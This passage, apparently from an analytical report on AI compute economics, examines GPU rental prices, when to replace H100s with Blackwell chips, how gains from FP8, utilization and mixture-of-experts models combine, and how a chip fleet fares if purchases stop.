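Kshirsagar replied that there are too few buyers of used chips to absorb the volume Nvidia sells, which exceeds $115 billion a year. New generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months, before the market has absorbed the last one. A buyer of a used H100 needs power, cooling and a network, and most companies that have these are trying to sell chips themselves. He cited December 2025 rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and concluded that prices had fallen to operating costs plus a small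 margin.

The H100's price has since moved the other way.

| Date | H100, dollars per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over 8.00 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | 4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | 3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | 2.10 | Index cited by Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | 2.75 | Spot |

Spot prices are for immediate use and usually differ from one-year contract prices, so only rows of the same type are strictly comparable. One-year contract prices rose 38% in five months. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

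This could mean that old chips stay useful or only that new ones are scarce, but the rise in price points to scarcity. H100s did not become 38% more useful in five months, and CoreWeave reported higher prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in the same quarter, which suggests a common cause, such as demand outgrowing supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them about 3.4-fold. It called the comparison highly uncertain, but a gap that wide would raise the rental price of almost any working chip.

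Prices at the bottom of the market are a better guide to usefulness. In December 2025, when Kshirsagar saw an oversupply, an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour. Zeoli estimates that power and space for one cost about $0.40 an hour, so the rent was more than three times the running cost, which is hardly a small margin. The H100's lowest contract price was more than four times its running cost.

The narrow gap between the two rents may also mean that the A100 is more useful than its computing speed suggests. An H100 does 3.2 times as many BF16 operations per second but rented for only 1.6 times as much, and its memory bandwidth is also about 1.6 times that of the 80 GB A100. One pair of prices can't prove that customers pay for bandwidth, but it would make sense if many of them were serving models, where memory is usually the limit.

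The contract until 2029 is limited evidence that the A100 will remain useful. The customer may expect it to, or may have wanted any chip it could get in a shortage, and it is hard to tell which without the price for the later years. Most likely, usefulness keeps rents well above running costs, and the shortage explains most of the increase during 2026. If supply catches up, H100 rents should fall again, but the chips should still have some value.

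### What older chips lack

Peak arithmetic speed overstates how well old chips do some kinds of work. Capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, while capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* and applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

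From these two numbers one can estimate how much better the new chips were. Set the old fleet at 1 on both measures. The year's additions then brought 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of capacity for agents:

3.6 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.3

The new chips could do about 2.3 times as much agent work per eight-bit operation as the fleet they joined. That fleet already included Blackwells, so the gap between a new chip and an H100 is probably wider.

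Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 GB when stored at four bits per parameter. By Epoch AI's figures, its cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes another 0.28 GB. A 128,000-token conversation, which an agent might have while working on a large program, therefore needs about 4.5 GB of cache. Nvidia sells GB200s in racks of 72 chips with fast links between all of them. Each rack has 13,400 GB of memory with a total bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. An H100 server has eight chips and 640 GB of memory.

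| Chips that share one copy of the model | Conversations per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 4 | 160 |
| 72 H100s (nine servers) | 16 | 680 |
| 72 GB200s (one rack) | 40 | 1,700 |

These figures are upper limits, which assume that memory bandwidth is the only constraint and that the chips have already processed the prompts. A GB200 generates more than ten times as many tokens as an H100 in a single server. With nine servers working together, it generates 2.5 times as many, about the same as the ratio of memory per chip.

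Most of the H100's disadvantage in this case thus comes from how few chips its fast links connect. As with Qwen3.8, an owner can recover part of the loss by spreading the model over several servers. Depending on how good its network is, a site may get anywhere from little to most of the fourfold gain.

H100s trail newer chips by less on work that depends less on memory and links between chips, such as small models that fit on one chip or jobs with long prompts and short answers. Owners of mixed fleets can therefore keep H100s useful by assigning them this work and running long agent sessions on newer chips.

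### Replacing H100s at a site with fixed power

Data centres often have no spare power, so each old chip takes up capacity that a new one could use. Kshirsagar argues that H100s at such sites will become untenable at any rental price once Blackwell is widely available, citing an index by which Blackwell is about 25 times as efficient.

The specifications suggest a much smaller gap. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a GB200 up to 1,200.

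| Per kilowatt of chip power | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.43 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Eight-bit arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Memory | 114 GB | 155 GB | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 4.8 TB | 6.7 TB | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic in the shortest format, per second | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ (FP8) | 8.3 × 10¹⁵ (FP4) | 2.9 |

Counting whole servers would improve the GB200's relative results a little, because an H100 server uses a larger share of its power on parts other than GPUs, but no entry comes near a factor of 25. A factor that large is possible only for work that suits H100s very badly, such as running a huge model at high speed for each user.

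Replacement also costs money. The site pays for the same power and space either way, so those costs cancel out. What remains is the rent from the new chips, the rent lost from the old ones, and the price of the new chips. Replacement pays if:

k > (power of new chip ÷ power of old chip) + (hourly cost of buying the new chip ÷ hourly rent of the old chip)

Here k is the rent of a new chip divided by the rent of an old one. Suppose a GB200 costs $60,000 with its share of the rack and network, and works 6,132 hours a year for five years. The purchase then costs $1.96 for each working hour. With H100s at $2.35 an hour:

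1,200 ÷ 700 + 1.96 ÷ 2.35 ≈ 2.5

To justify replacing H100s, a GB200 has to rent for about $6 an hour, or 2.5 times as much as an H100. Per kilowatt, H100s bring in $3.36 an hour in rent, and GB200s have to bring in $5. The price is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out interest, the resale value of the H100s and the cost of rebuilding. GB200 racks also need liquid cooling, which many older halls lack.

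If rents follow the work that chips can do, the answer depends on the kind of work.

| Comparison | New chip relative to H100-class chip |
|---|---|
| Useful arithmetic in training, Reflection AI's GB300s against DeepSeek's H800s | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB200 | 2.4 |
| Peak eight-bit arithmetic, GB200 | 2.5 |
| Agent work, estimated from Li's growth figures | About 5.6 |
| Long conversations with Kimi K2.6, one rack against one H100 server | More than 10 |

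The fourth row is only a rough guess, because it multiplies the 2.5 H100-equivalents of a typical Blackwell by the factor of 2.3 from the growth figures (2.25 before rounding). Replacement looks clearly worthwhile for serving agents and roughly breaks even for work that needs arithmetic or bandwidth alone. For training, the ratio of 1.4 in the first row is too low to justify replacement. GB300s draw twice as much power as H100s, so at that ratio they would lower the site's output even if they were free. The 1.4 figure compares two companies with different models and software, and it will probably rise because training programs for Blackwell are still improving.

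High rents make an H100 more profitable, but they also make it easier to recover the price of a replacement. When the H100's rent was at its low of $1.70 an hour, a GB200 would have had to rent for 2.9 times as much to justify replacing it, compared with 2.4 times at $2.75. A shortage keeps old chips in service mainly because new ones are hard to get, and less because replacing the old ones would be a bad investment.

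If a company can't buy new chips, retiring an H100 leaves an empty slot, so the chip is worth running until its work is worth less than about $0.40 an hour. A100 rents have fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. If H100 contracts fell at that rate from $2.35 in March 2026, they would reach $0.40 in about nine years, and H100s would still be worth running after software support likely ends. If contract prices halved every year, as H100 rents did from 2023 to 2025, they would reach $0.40 late in 2028. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because the 2023–2025 decline followed an exceptional shortage in 2023.

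### What a longer life adds

Keeping chips for more years adds surprisingly little to a fast-growing fleet. If the fleet's computing power grows g times a year, it was gᵃ times smaller a years ago, and everything installed then is now at least a years old. Therefore:

share of capacity older than a years = 1 ÷ gᵃ

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a long-run growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips older than three years make up 2.8% of capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which raises their share to 6.4%.

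The same number gives the gain from doubling the chips' life. A fleet that retires its chips after L years keeps 1 − 1 ÷ gᴸ of everything it has ever installed. Retiring them after 2L years raises that share to 1 − 1 ÷ g²ᴸ, which is (1 + 1 ÷ gᴸ) times as large.

| Growth per year | Older than 3 years | Older than 5 years | Gain from retiring chips at 6 years instead of 3 | Months of growth that the gain replaces |
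|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| 2.5 times | 6.4% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 0.8 |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 13% | 30% | 7.7 |

Sales data fit the calculation fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that companies bought about 0.28 million H100-equivalents in 2022. These made up only 1.4% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, because sales rose unusually fast in 2023. Companies bought about 1.6 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, so if the total is roughly 50 million at the end of 2026, chips at least three years old will make up about 3% of it.

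In Zeoli's model, the number of installed cards grows by 50% a year and each card works for six years, so about 23% of the cards are more than three years old. These older cards matter a good deal to an accountant, who has to value each one, but much less to total computing power, because newer cards are faster.

Old chips also use only a modest amount of power. By the same sales estimates, companies bought about a million A100s and A800s from 2022 onwards. At 400 watts each, they draw about 400 megawatts and provide 0.32 million H100-equivalents. Using that power for GB200s would provide about 0.86 million. The difference is less than 3% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so replacing the A100s would add little to the world's total.

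H100s will matter more because there are so many of them. Excluding H20s, Hopper chips totaled about 4.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Roughly a quarter date from 2022 and 2023, three-fifths from 2024, and the rest from 2025. Most will therefore be six years old in 2030, when Nvidia might drop support for them if it follows the precedent of the V100.

For a single company, the benefit of keeping chips longer depends on its own growth rate. If its fleet grows 1.5-fold a year, keeping chips for six years instead of three adds as much computing power as almost eight months of growth. If it buys the same amount of computing power every year, the longer service life eventually doubles its fleet. If it stops buying chips, its remaining computing power depends on when it retires the old ones.

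## How large the combined gain is

A company that still trains dense models in BF16 could get roughly three to ten times as much effective compute out of the H100s it already has. A company that already uses FP8 and mixture-of-experts models can expect about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much.

The argument that efficiency can replace purchases rests on four premises:

1. Each measure raises effective compute.
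2. The gains multiply.
3. Companies haven't used them up yet.
4. The extra compute makes models more capable.

The evidence supports the first premise, though the ranges are wide. Moving to FP8 changed training speed by between −6% and about +60%. Better operation of the same chips gave Reflection AI 26% more progress per day, and mixture-of-experts models needed between a half and a seventh of the operations of dense ones. The third premise holds for utilization, which averaged only 17% across NVIDIA's language-model training. The premise probably fails for FP8 and sparsity at the companies with the most chips, because most of them seem to have adopted both. The second and fourth premises weaken the argument most.

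### Why separately measured gains don't multiply

Effective compute is the product of several factors, so the factors for a single system always multiply. But companies usually take each gain from a separate test, and one change can alter how much another helps.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how large this error can be. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time, including its normalization and its optimizer, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They also measured the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient, so the prediction was almost three times too high. The experiment used small models and different techniques,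 so the shortfall doesn't carry over directly to number formats or utilization.

On an installed fleet, the gain from FP8 overlaps with the gain from higher MFU unless the company always measures MFU against the BF16 peak. It also overlaps with the gain from sparsity. FP8 sped up some dense models by 50% or more, but on Hopper chips it changed the speed of two large mixture-of-experts models by only −6% to +3%. Mixture-of-experts models also send more data between chips, which lowers the MFU a Hopper fleet can reach from about 50% to 35–40%.

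Two complete training runs suggest how these effects combine. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, although both trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the operations of each run by its total chip-hours gives nearly the same speed:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 328 TFLOP/s per chip

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s per chip

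DeepSeek used FP8 and Meta used BF16, yet their chips did useful arithmetic at the same rate, so DeepSeek's whole saving in chip-hours came from needing fewer operations. FP8 and DeepSeek's communication software may only have offset the traffic between experts and the slower links of its H800s. Without FP8 and that software, the sparse model would probably have saved fewer chip-hours.

Longer service life counts as a factor in the combined gain only if the company would otherwise have retired the chips. If half of a fleet of 100,000 chips reaches its planned retirement date, keeping those chips gives the company twice the capacity it would have had without them, but no more than it had the day before.

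### One fleet with two different owners

A fleet of 100,000 H100s has a combined BF16 peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Suppose one owner, the laggard, trains dense models in BF16, while another, the leader, already uses FP8 and mixture-of-experts models. The table's illustrative columns contain round guesses. The measured columns replace these with values from real runs and benchmarks where they exist, but the starting MFU of 35% is still an assumption.

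| Factor | Laggard, illustrative | Laggard, measured | Leader, illustrative | Leader, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1.3 | Included in MFU | 1.1 | Included in MFU |
| MFU | 1.29 (35% → 45%) | 1.14 (35% → 40%) | 1.1 | 1.14 (35% → 40%) |
| Useful hours | 1.33 (60% → 80%) | 1.26 (73% → 92%) | 1.1 | 1.03 (92% → 95%) |
| Sparsity | 3 | 2 to 7.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Combined | 6.7 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

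With the illustrative inputs, the laggard goes from 1.8 × 10²⁴ useful operations per day to the equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁵, counted in operations of its old dense model.

The measured inputs change the combined gain mostly by treating number formats and MFU as one factor instead of two. The 40% ceiling for mixture-of-experts models already allows for FP8, because DeepSeek-V3, the only full Hopper run behind that ceiling, used FP8 to reach 35% of the BF16 peak. Shorter number formats and better software together therefore make the laggard's chips 1.14 times as fast, compared with 1.68 times (1.3 × 1.29) under the illustrative inputs.

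The figures for useful hours come from Reflection AI's run before and after its relaunch. A leader would start with about 92% of its hours useful, as Reflection AI reached, and might rise to 95%, roughly the share in Microsoft AI's run by the same definition. For sparsity, the leader's best documented option is to double the number of experts in a model like Qwen3.8. That would save up to 23% of the operations, a gain of up to 1.3 times, but slower operations on Hopper chips could cancel the entire saving.

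Most of the laggard's gain is catching up with the leader. Using the measured inputs, and assuming one operation of a sparse model is worth three of a dense one, the laggard goes from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ dense-equivalent operations per day. This is about a fourfold improvement, but it puts the laggard only 14% above the leader's starting point of 8.3 × 10²⁴.

### The assumption that matters most

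The next table varies one assumption at a time for the laggard. The starting case uses the measured inputs and a threefold saving from sparsity, which give a combined gain of 4.3 times.

| Assumption | Starting case | Range tried | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from mixture of experts | 3 | 2 to 7.2 | 2.9 to 10.4 |
| MFU before the changes | 35% | 50% to 25% | 3.0 to 6.1 |
| MFU after the changes | 40% | 25% to 40% | 2.7 to 4.3 |
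| Useful hours before the changes | 73% | 90% to 60% | 3.5 to 5.3 |

The saving from mixture of experts is both the most important input and the least certain. Its low value comes from earlier papers that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, and its high value comes from the Ling team's formula at 10²² operations.

The combined gain depends even more on whether the company still trains dense models than on the size of that saving. Without the switch to mixture-of-experts models, the laggard's measured gain falls from 4.3 times to 1.4 times, which is within the leader's range. The large multiples therefore apply mainly to companies and research groups that have not yet switched, which, judging by the leading open models, include few of the largest developers.

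A laggard also doesn't have to change everything at once. If it only fixes its operations, it gains a factor of 1.26 within weeks without risking the quality of its models. Sparsity gives a larger gain but requires training a new model.

### What a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

The fleet of 100,000 H100s is large enough to train many of today's leading models. At 35% of the BF16 peak, it performs 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days:

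10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

With 92% useful hours the run takes 36 days, and with 73% it takes 46.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. On the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports both disclosures. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models.

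According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public evidence, replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He also halved his guess for the Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. At 35% of the BF16 peak, 25,000 H100s would take about four and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

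McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, and says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't see its competitors' data, so that comparison is a guess. OpenAI has also improved its models without a larger training run. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

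According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. If he is right, a company with 100,000 H100s already has enough chips for the final training run of a leading model, though it may not have enough for the experiments needed to design that run.

### Why companies need far more chips than the final run

Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them had trained at 35% of their peak BF16 throughput, they would have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than three days. A dozen such runs would have taken less than a tenth of a year.

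One run of this size would also be a small part of Anthropic's spending, at about 2% of a single quarter's compute and infrastructure costs. Renting 100,000 H100s for 33 days at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $190 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

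Much of the rest goes to serving users. Generating a token takes a third of the operations of training on one, so a model that generates three times as many tokens as it trained on uses as many operations as its training did. But serving also has a much lower MFU. If a company trains at 35% and serves at 5%, the break-even point in chip-hours is:

3 × 5% ÷ 35% ≈ 0.43

Once users have received 43% as many tokens as the model trained on, serving has taken more chip time than training.

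Research takes another large share of compute. Kaplan says compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Synthetic data is text that one model, the teacher, writes to train another, the student. The student's training total probably leaves out the operations the teacher used to write that text, so a small final run can depend on a lot of earlier computation.

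A company that can't buy more chips has to serve users, run experiments and train its final model on the same fleet. If half of its 100,000 H100s serve users and a quarter run experiments, 25,000 remain for the final training run, which then takes more than four months instead of one.

Making only the final training run more efficient does little for the company's other work. Suppose the laggard's gain of 4.3 times applies only to the quarter of its chips used for that run. It can then do the same run with about 6% of the fleet, which leaves 26% more chips for serving and experiments. To gain 4.3 times across the whole fleet, the company has to improve every kind of work by that much, and many of the remedies differ. Serving efficiency, for example, depends on memory and on how many users share a copy of the model.

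More compute for experiments also speeds up research less than proportionally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here can come from people or AI. Doubling research compute with the same labour makes progress 37% faster. A 4.3-fold gain would nearly double the rate of progress, while the leader's 1.2- to 1.5-fold gain would raise the rate by about 8 to 20%. The exponents are assumptions, but some diminishing return is likely, since extra chips help only if there are ideas to test on them. The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which freed compute makes models better, but less than proportionally.

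### How this compares with overall algorithmic progress

The best-known recent estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

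The constant k measures how much capability grows with compute if the developer keeps its methods and data the same. The term b measures how good those methods and data are. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving was:

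e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

Small differences in k greatly change the result. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is from one (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given level of capability. This measures how quickly the compute needed to catch up with the leading models falls, and catching up is easier than reaching that level first.

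None of these figures can simply be multiplied into the fleet's combined gain, because both include the savings from sparse architectures. Multiplying the laggard's 4.3 by six would count those savings twice. Nothing else overlaps, since these figures count the operations a model needs, and they stay almost unchanged when a company raises its MFU, prevents crashes or switches to FP8 to get more operations from its chips. The one-time threefold saving from experts is also modest, since progress at sixfold a year delivers as much in a little over seven months.

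Utilization has contributed little to past progress for another reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that engineers have had to work hard just to keep utilization steady as chips became faster and clusters larger. A commenter added that MFU in well-documented large runs had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. A company with a fixed fleet doesn't have this problem. Its chips and network stay the same, so its software improvements accumulate until they reach the hardware's limits. For example, MFU on the same type of H100 cluster rose from 34% to 54% in 2024.

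Better data probably explains more of the overall progress than sparsity does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The most recent recipe came from OLMo 2, a dense model, so the 3.7 includes no gain from mixture of experts.

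Improvements to data and to the model hardly interfered with each other, unlike the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Simply adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. A company can therefore expect most of the benefit of better data on top of what it gains from its chips. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Together, the data and model improvements amount to less than a doubling per year, well below sixfold, and the experiment left out post-training.

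Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, show how much capability post-training can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though o3 had a higher pretraining loss (0.902 against 0.876). Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of these differences. It takes compute, but the gain comes from using that compute in a new way, not from getting more operations out of a chip.

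A company with a fixed fleet can also use better data and training methods, which over several years are likely to add more capability than all the measures in the table combined. The gain depends on the size of the company's training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a company lacks the compute to exploit them.

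### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese companies have had limited supplies of chips since 2022. They have still expanded their fleets by buying export versions of Nvidia's chips and domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend, but those fleets remain much smaller than American ones. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

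DeepSeek shows how much a developer can get from such a fleet. It combined eight-bit training, a very sparse model and software designed around the H800's slow links. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3% of 10²⁶ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H800s would have finished in 28 hours. Neither figure includes the experiments that led to the final model.

The same success means that companies like DeepSeek have little left to gain from these measures. They are leaders in the sense used above, so they can realistically expect a further gain of 1.2 to 1.5 times on Hopper chips. America's share of compute is about seven times China's. Even the laggard's 4.3-fold gain would not close that gap, and American developers can use the same methods. Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1, for example, is even sparser than DeepSeek-V3.

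It is also unclear how much of this work the export controls caused. American companies that could buy more chips also adopted sparse models and shorter number formats, because efficiency saves money at any scale. The controls most clearly affected details such as DeepSeek's communication software, which mattered more on chips with slow links. Published cases also cover single models and provide little information about how many chip-hours Chinese companies lose between runs.

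Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger existing model, called the teacher. Epoch AI's account of software progress cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation can save far more than FP8 or a better MFU, but it works best for companies behind the frontier, because someone must first use the compute to train the teacher. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether Chinese companies could keep up with the frontier through distillation and talent.

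## How quickly the gain runs out

A company that already trains sparse models in FP8 has little left to gain from its H100s. The world's fleet grows by as much in two to five months. A company that has not yet adopted these methods can gain more, equal to about a year and a half of fleet growth. Each of these gains comes only once. After that, what a company gets from its chips depends on how long they last and how quickly researchers find new methods.

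### What stops each measure

Some limits are physical, and software cannot change them. Others are technical, and better engineering can raise them up to a point. The limit on keeping old chips is economic and changes with prices.

| Measure | Ceiling on Hopper chips | Kind of ceiling | Most a leader could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | No arithmetic below eight bits | Physical | Nothing |
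| MFU | About 50% for dense models, 35 to 40% for mixture-of-experts models | Technical | 1.14 times |
| Useful hours | 100% | Technical | 1.09 times |
| Sparsity | Memory for idle experts, slow links, shrinking savings | Physical and technical | 1.3 times |
| Longer service | Better uses for the power and space | Economic | Depends on how fast the fleet grows |

A leader that reached the first four ceilings together would have 1.6 times its present effective compute. Realistic improvements would give it 1.2 to 1.5 times, so even flawless engineering would add little more. An H100's power limit holds MFU to about 74%, below the theoretical 100%, and communication between chips takes up much of the rest.

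Gains in serving are also limited. Operators have two common ways to use the arithmetic units that sit idle while a chip waits for its memory, and both stop helping once those units are busy. Chunked prefill starts processing the next prompts during the wait. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each accepted token saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples the speed of writing answers and makes serving as a whole 1.6 to 2 times as fast, but it thinks most large providers already use it.

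Epoch AI compared its model of serving with 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs. The model fit best when it assumed the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their memory bandwidth. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. Allowing for these losses lowered the estimate for a rack of 72 GB200s from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Perfect software would therefore make that rack 1.6 times as fast, so real gains will be smaller.

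### One-off gains in months

The table shows how many months of fleet growth the leader's and the laggard's gains are worth.

| Combined gain | Months at 2.5-fold growth | Months at 3.3-fold growth | Months at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (leader, low) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 (leader, high) | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 (leader, illustrative; 1.73 before rounding) | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 4.3 (laggard, measured) | 19 | 15 | 13 |
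| 6.7 (laggard, illustrative) | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The last column fits the fastest-growing developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would make computing power grow faster than spending. But the price of GPU time rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

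Fourfold annual growth can't continue for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, after which they could hardly grow faster than the total. To keep growing fourfold then, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. When growth is slower, a one-off gain is worth more months of growth. If a company's fleet grows 1.5-fold a year, a 1.5-fold gain is worth a full year.

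The table assumes that the whole gain arrives at once. Reflection AI fixed its operations with a single relaunch, but NVIDIA needed eleven months to improve the MFU of its H100 cluster, and a lab can adopt a sparser architecture only with its next model. If rivals' fleets grow 2.5-fold a year, a leader that gains 1.3 times over a year falls behind from the first month. A laggard that gains 4.3 times over a year pulls ahead of a rival that only buys chips, but the rival catches up about 19 months after the gains begin.

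### If purchases stop

Suppose a leader's fleet has grown 2.5-fold every year and the company then stops buying. Over the first year it gets 1.3 times as much out of its chips. After that, only retirements change the total. If the fleet grew g times a year before the halt and every chip retires after L years, the share still in service t years after the halt is:

share in service = (1 − 1 ÷ g^(L − t)) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ g^L)

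The next table multiplies this share by the software gain. For comparison, the last column shows a company that keeps its yearly spending flat, makes the same software gain and retires its chips after six years. That column assumes a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.

| Years after the halt | Halt, four-year life | Halt, six-year life | Halt, eight-year life | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
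| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 13 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 17 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The company bought 60% of its capacity in the last year before the halt, so 60% retires within a single year. With a six-year life, effective compute stays above its starting level for more than four years, then falls to zero less than two years later. A longer life mainly postpones the drop. Faster growth before the halt makes the drop steeper. A fleet that grew 3.3-fold a year would lose 70% of its capacity in the final year.

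In reality the decline would be slower. A company without replacements would keep its working chips running, so breakdowns and the end of software support matter more than age. If 0.8 to 3% of the chips break each year, 78 to 94% will still work after eight years. With the software gain included, the company would then have 1.0 to 1.2 times the effective compute it had at the halt. No H100 is that old yet, though, and failures may become more common with age.

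After a halt, a company's effective compute may not shrink for many years, but the company quickly falls behind its competitors. A rival that makes the same software gain and keeps growing its installed compute 2.5-fold a year has more than six times as much effective compute after two years.

Flat spending is a much milder restriction, because each year's purchases add to chips that are still running. Before counting the software gain, the fleet grows 1.8-fold in the first year, and its growth then slows towards 30% a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the fleet would level off after about six years at 3.6 times its original size. Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect a slowdown in purchases to stop progress.

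Neither case describes the industry today. AI capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A halt is more likely to hit a single company that runs out of money, electricity or export licences.

### Whether new methods refill the stock

New efficiency gains may keep arriving, although the discussion so far assumes a fixed stock of them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a fleet that has stopped growing can deliver more capability each year from the same number of operations. A one-off gain would then matter less than the steady arrival of new ones.

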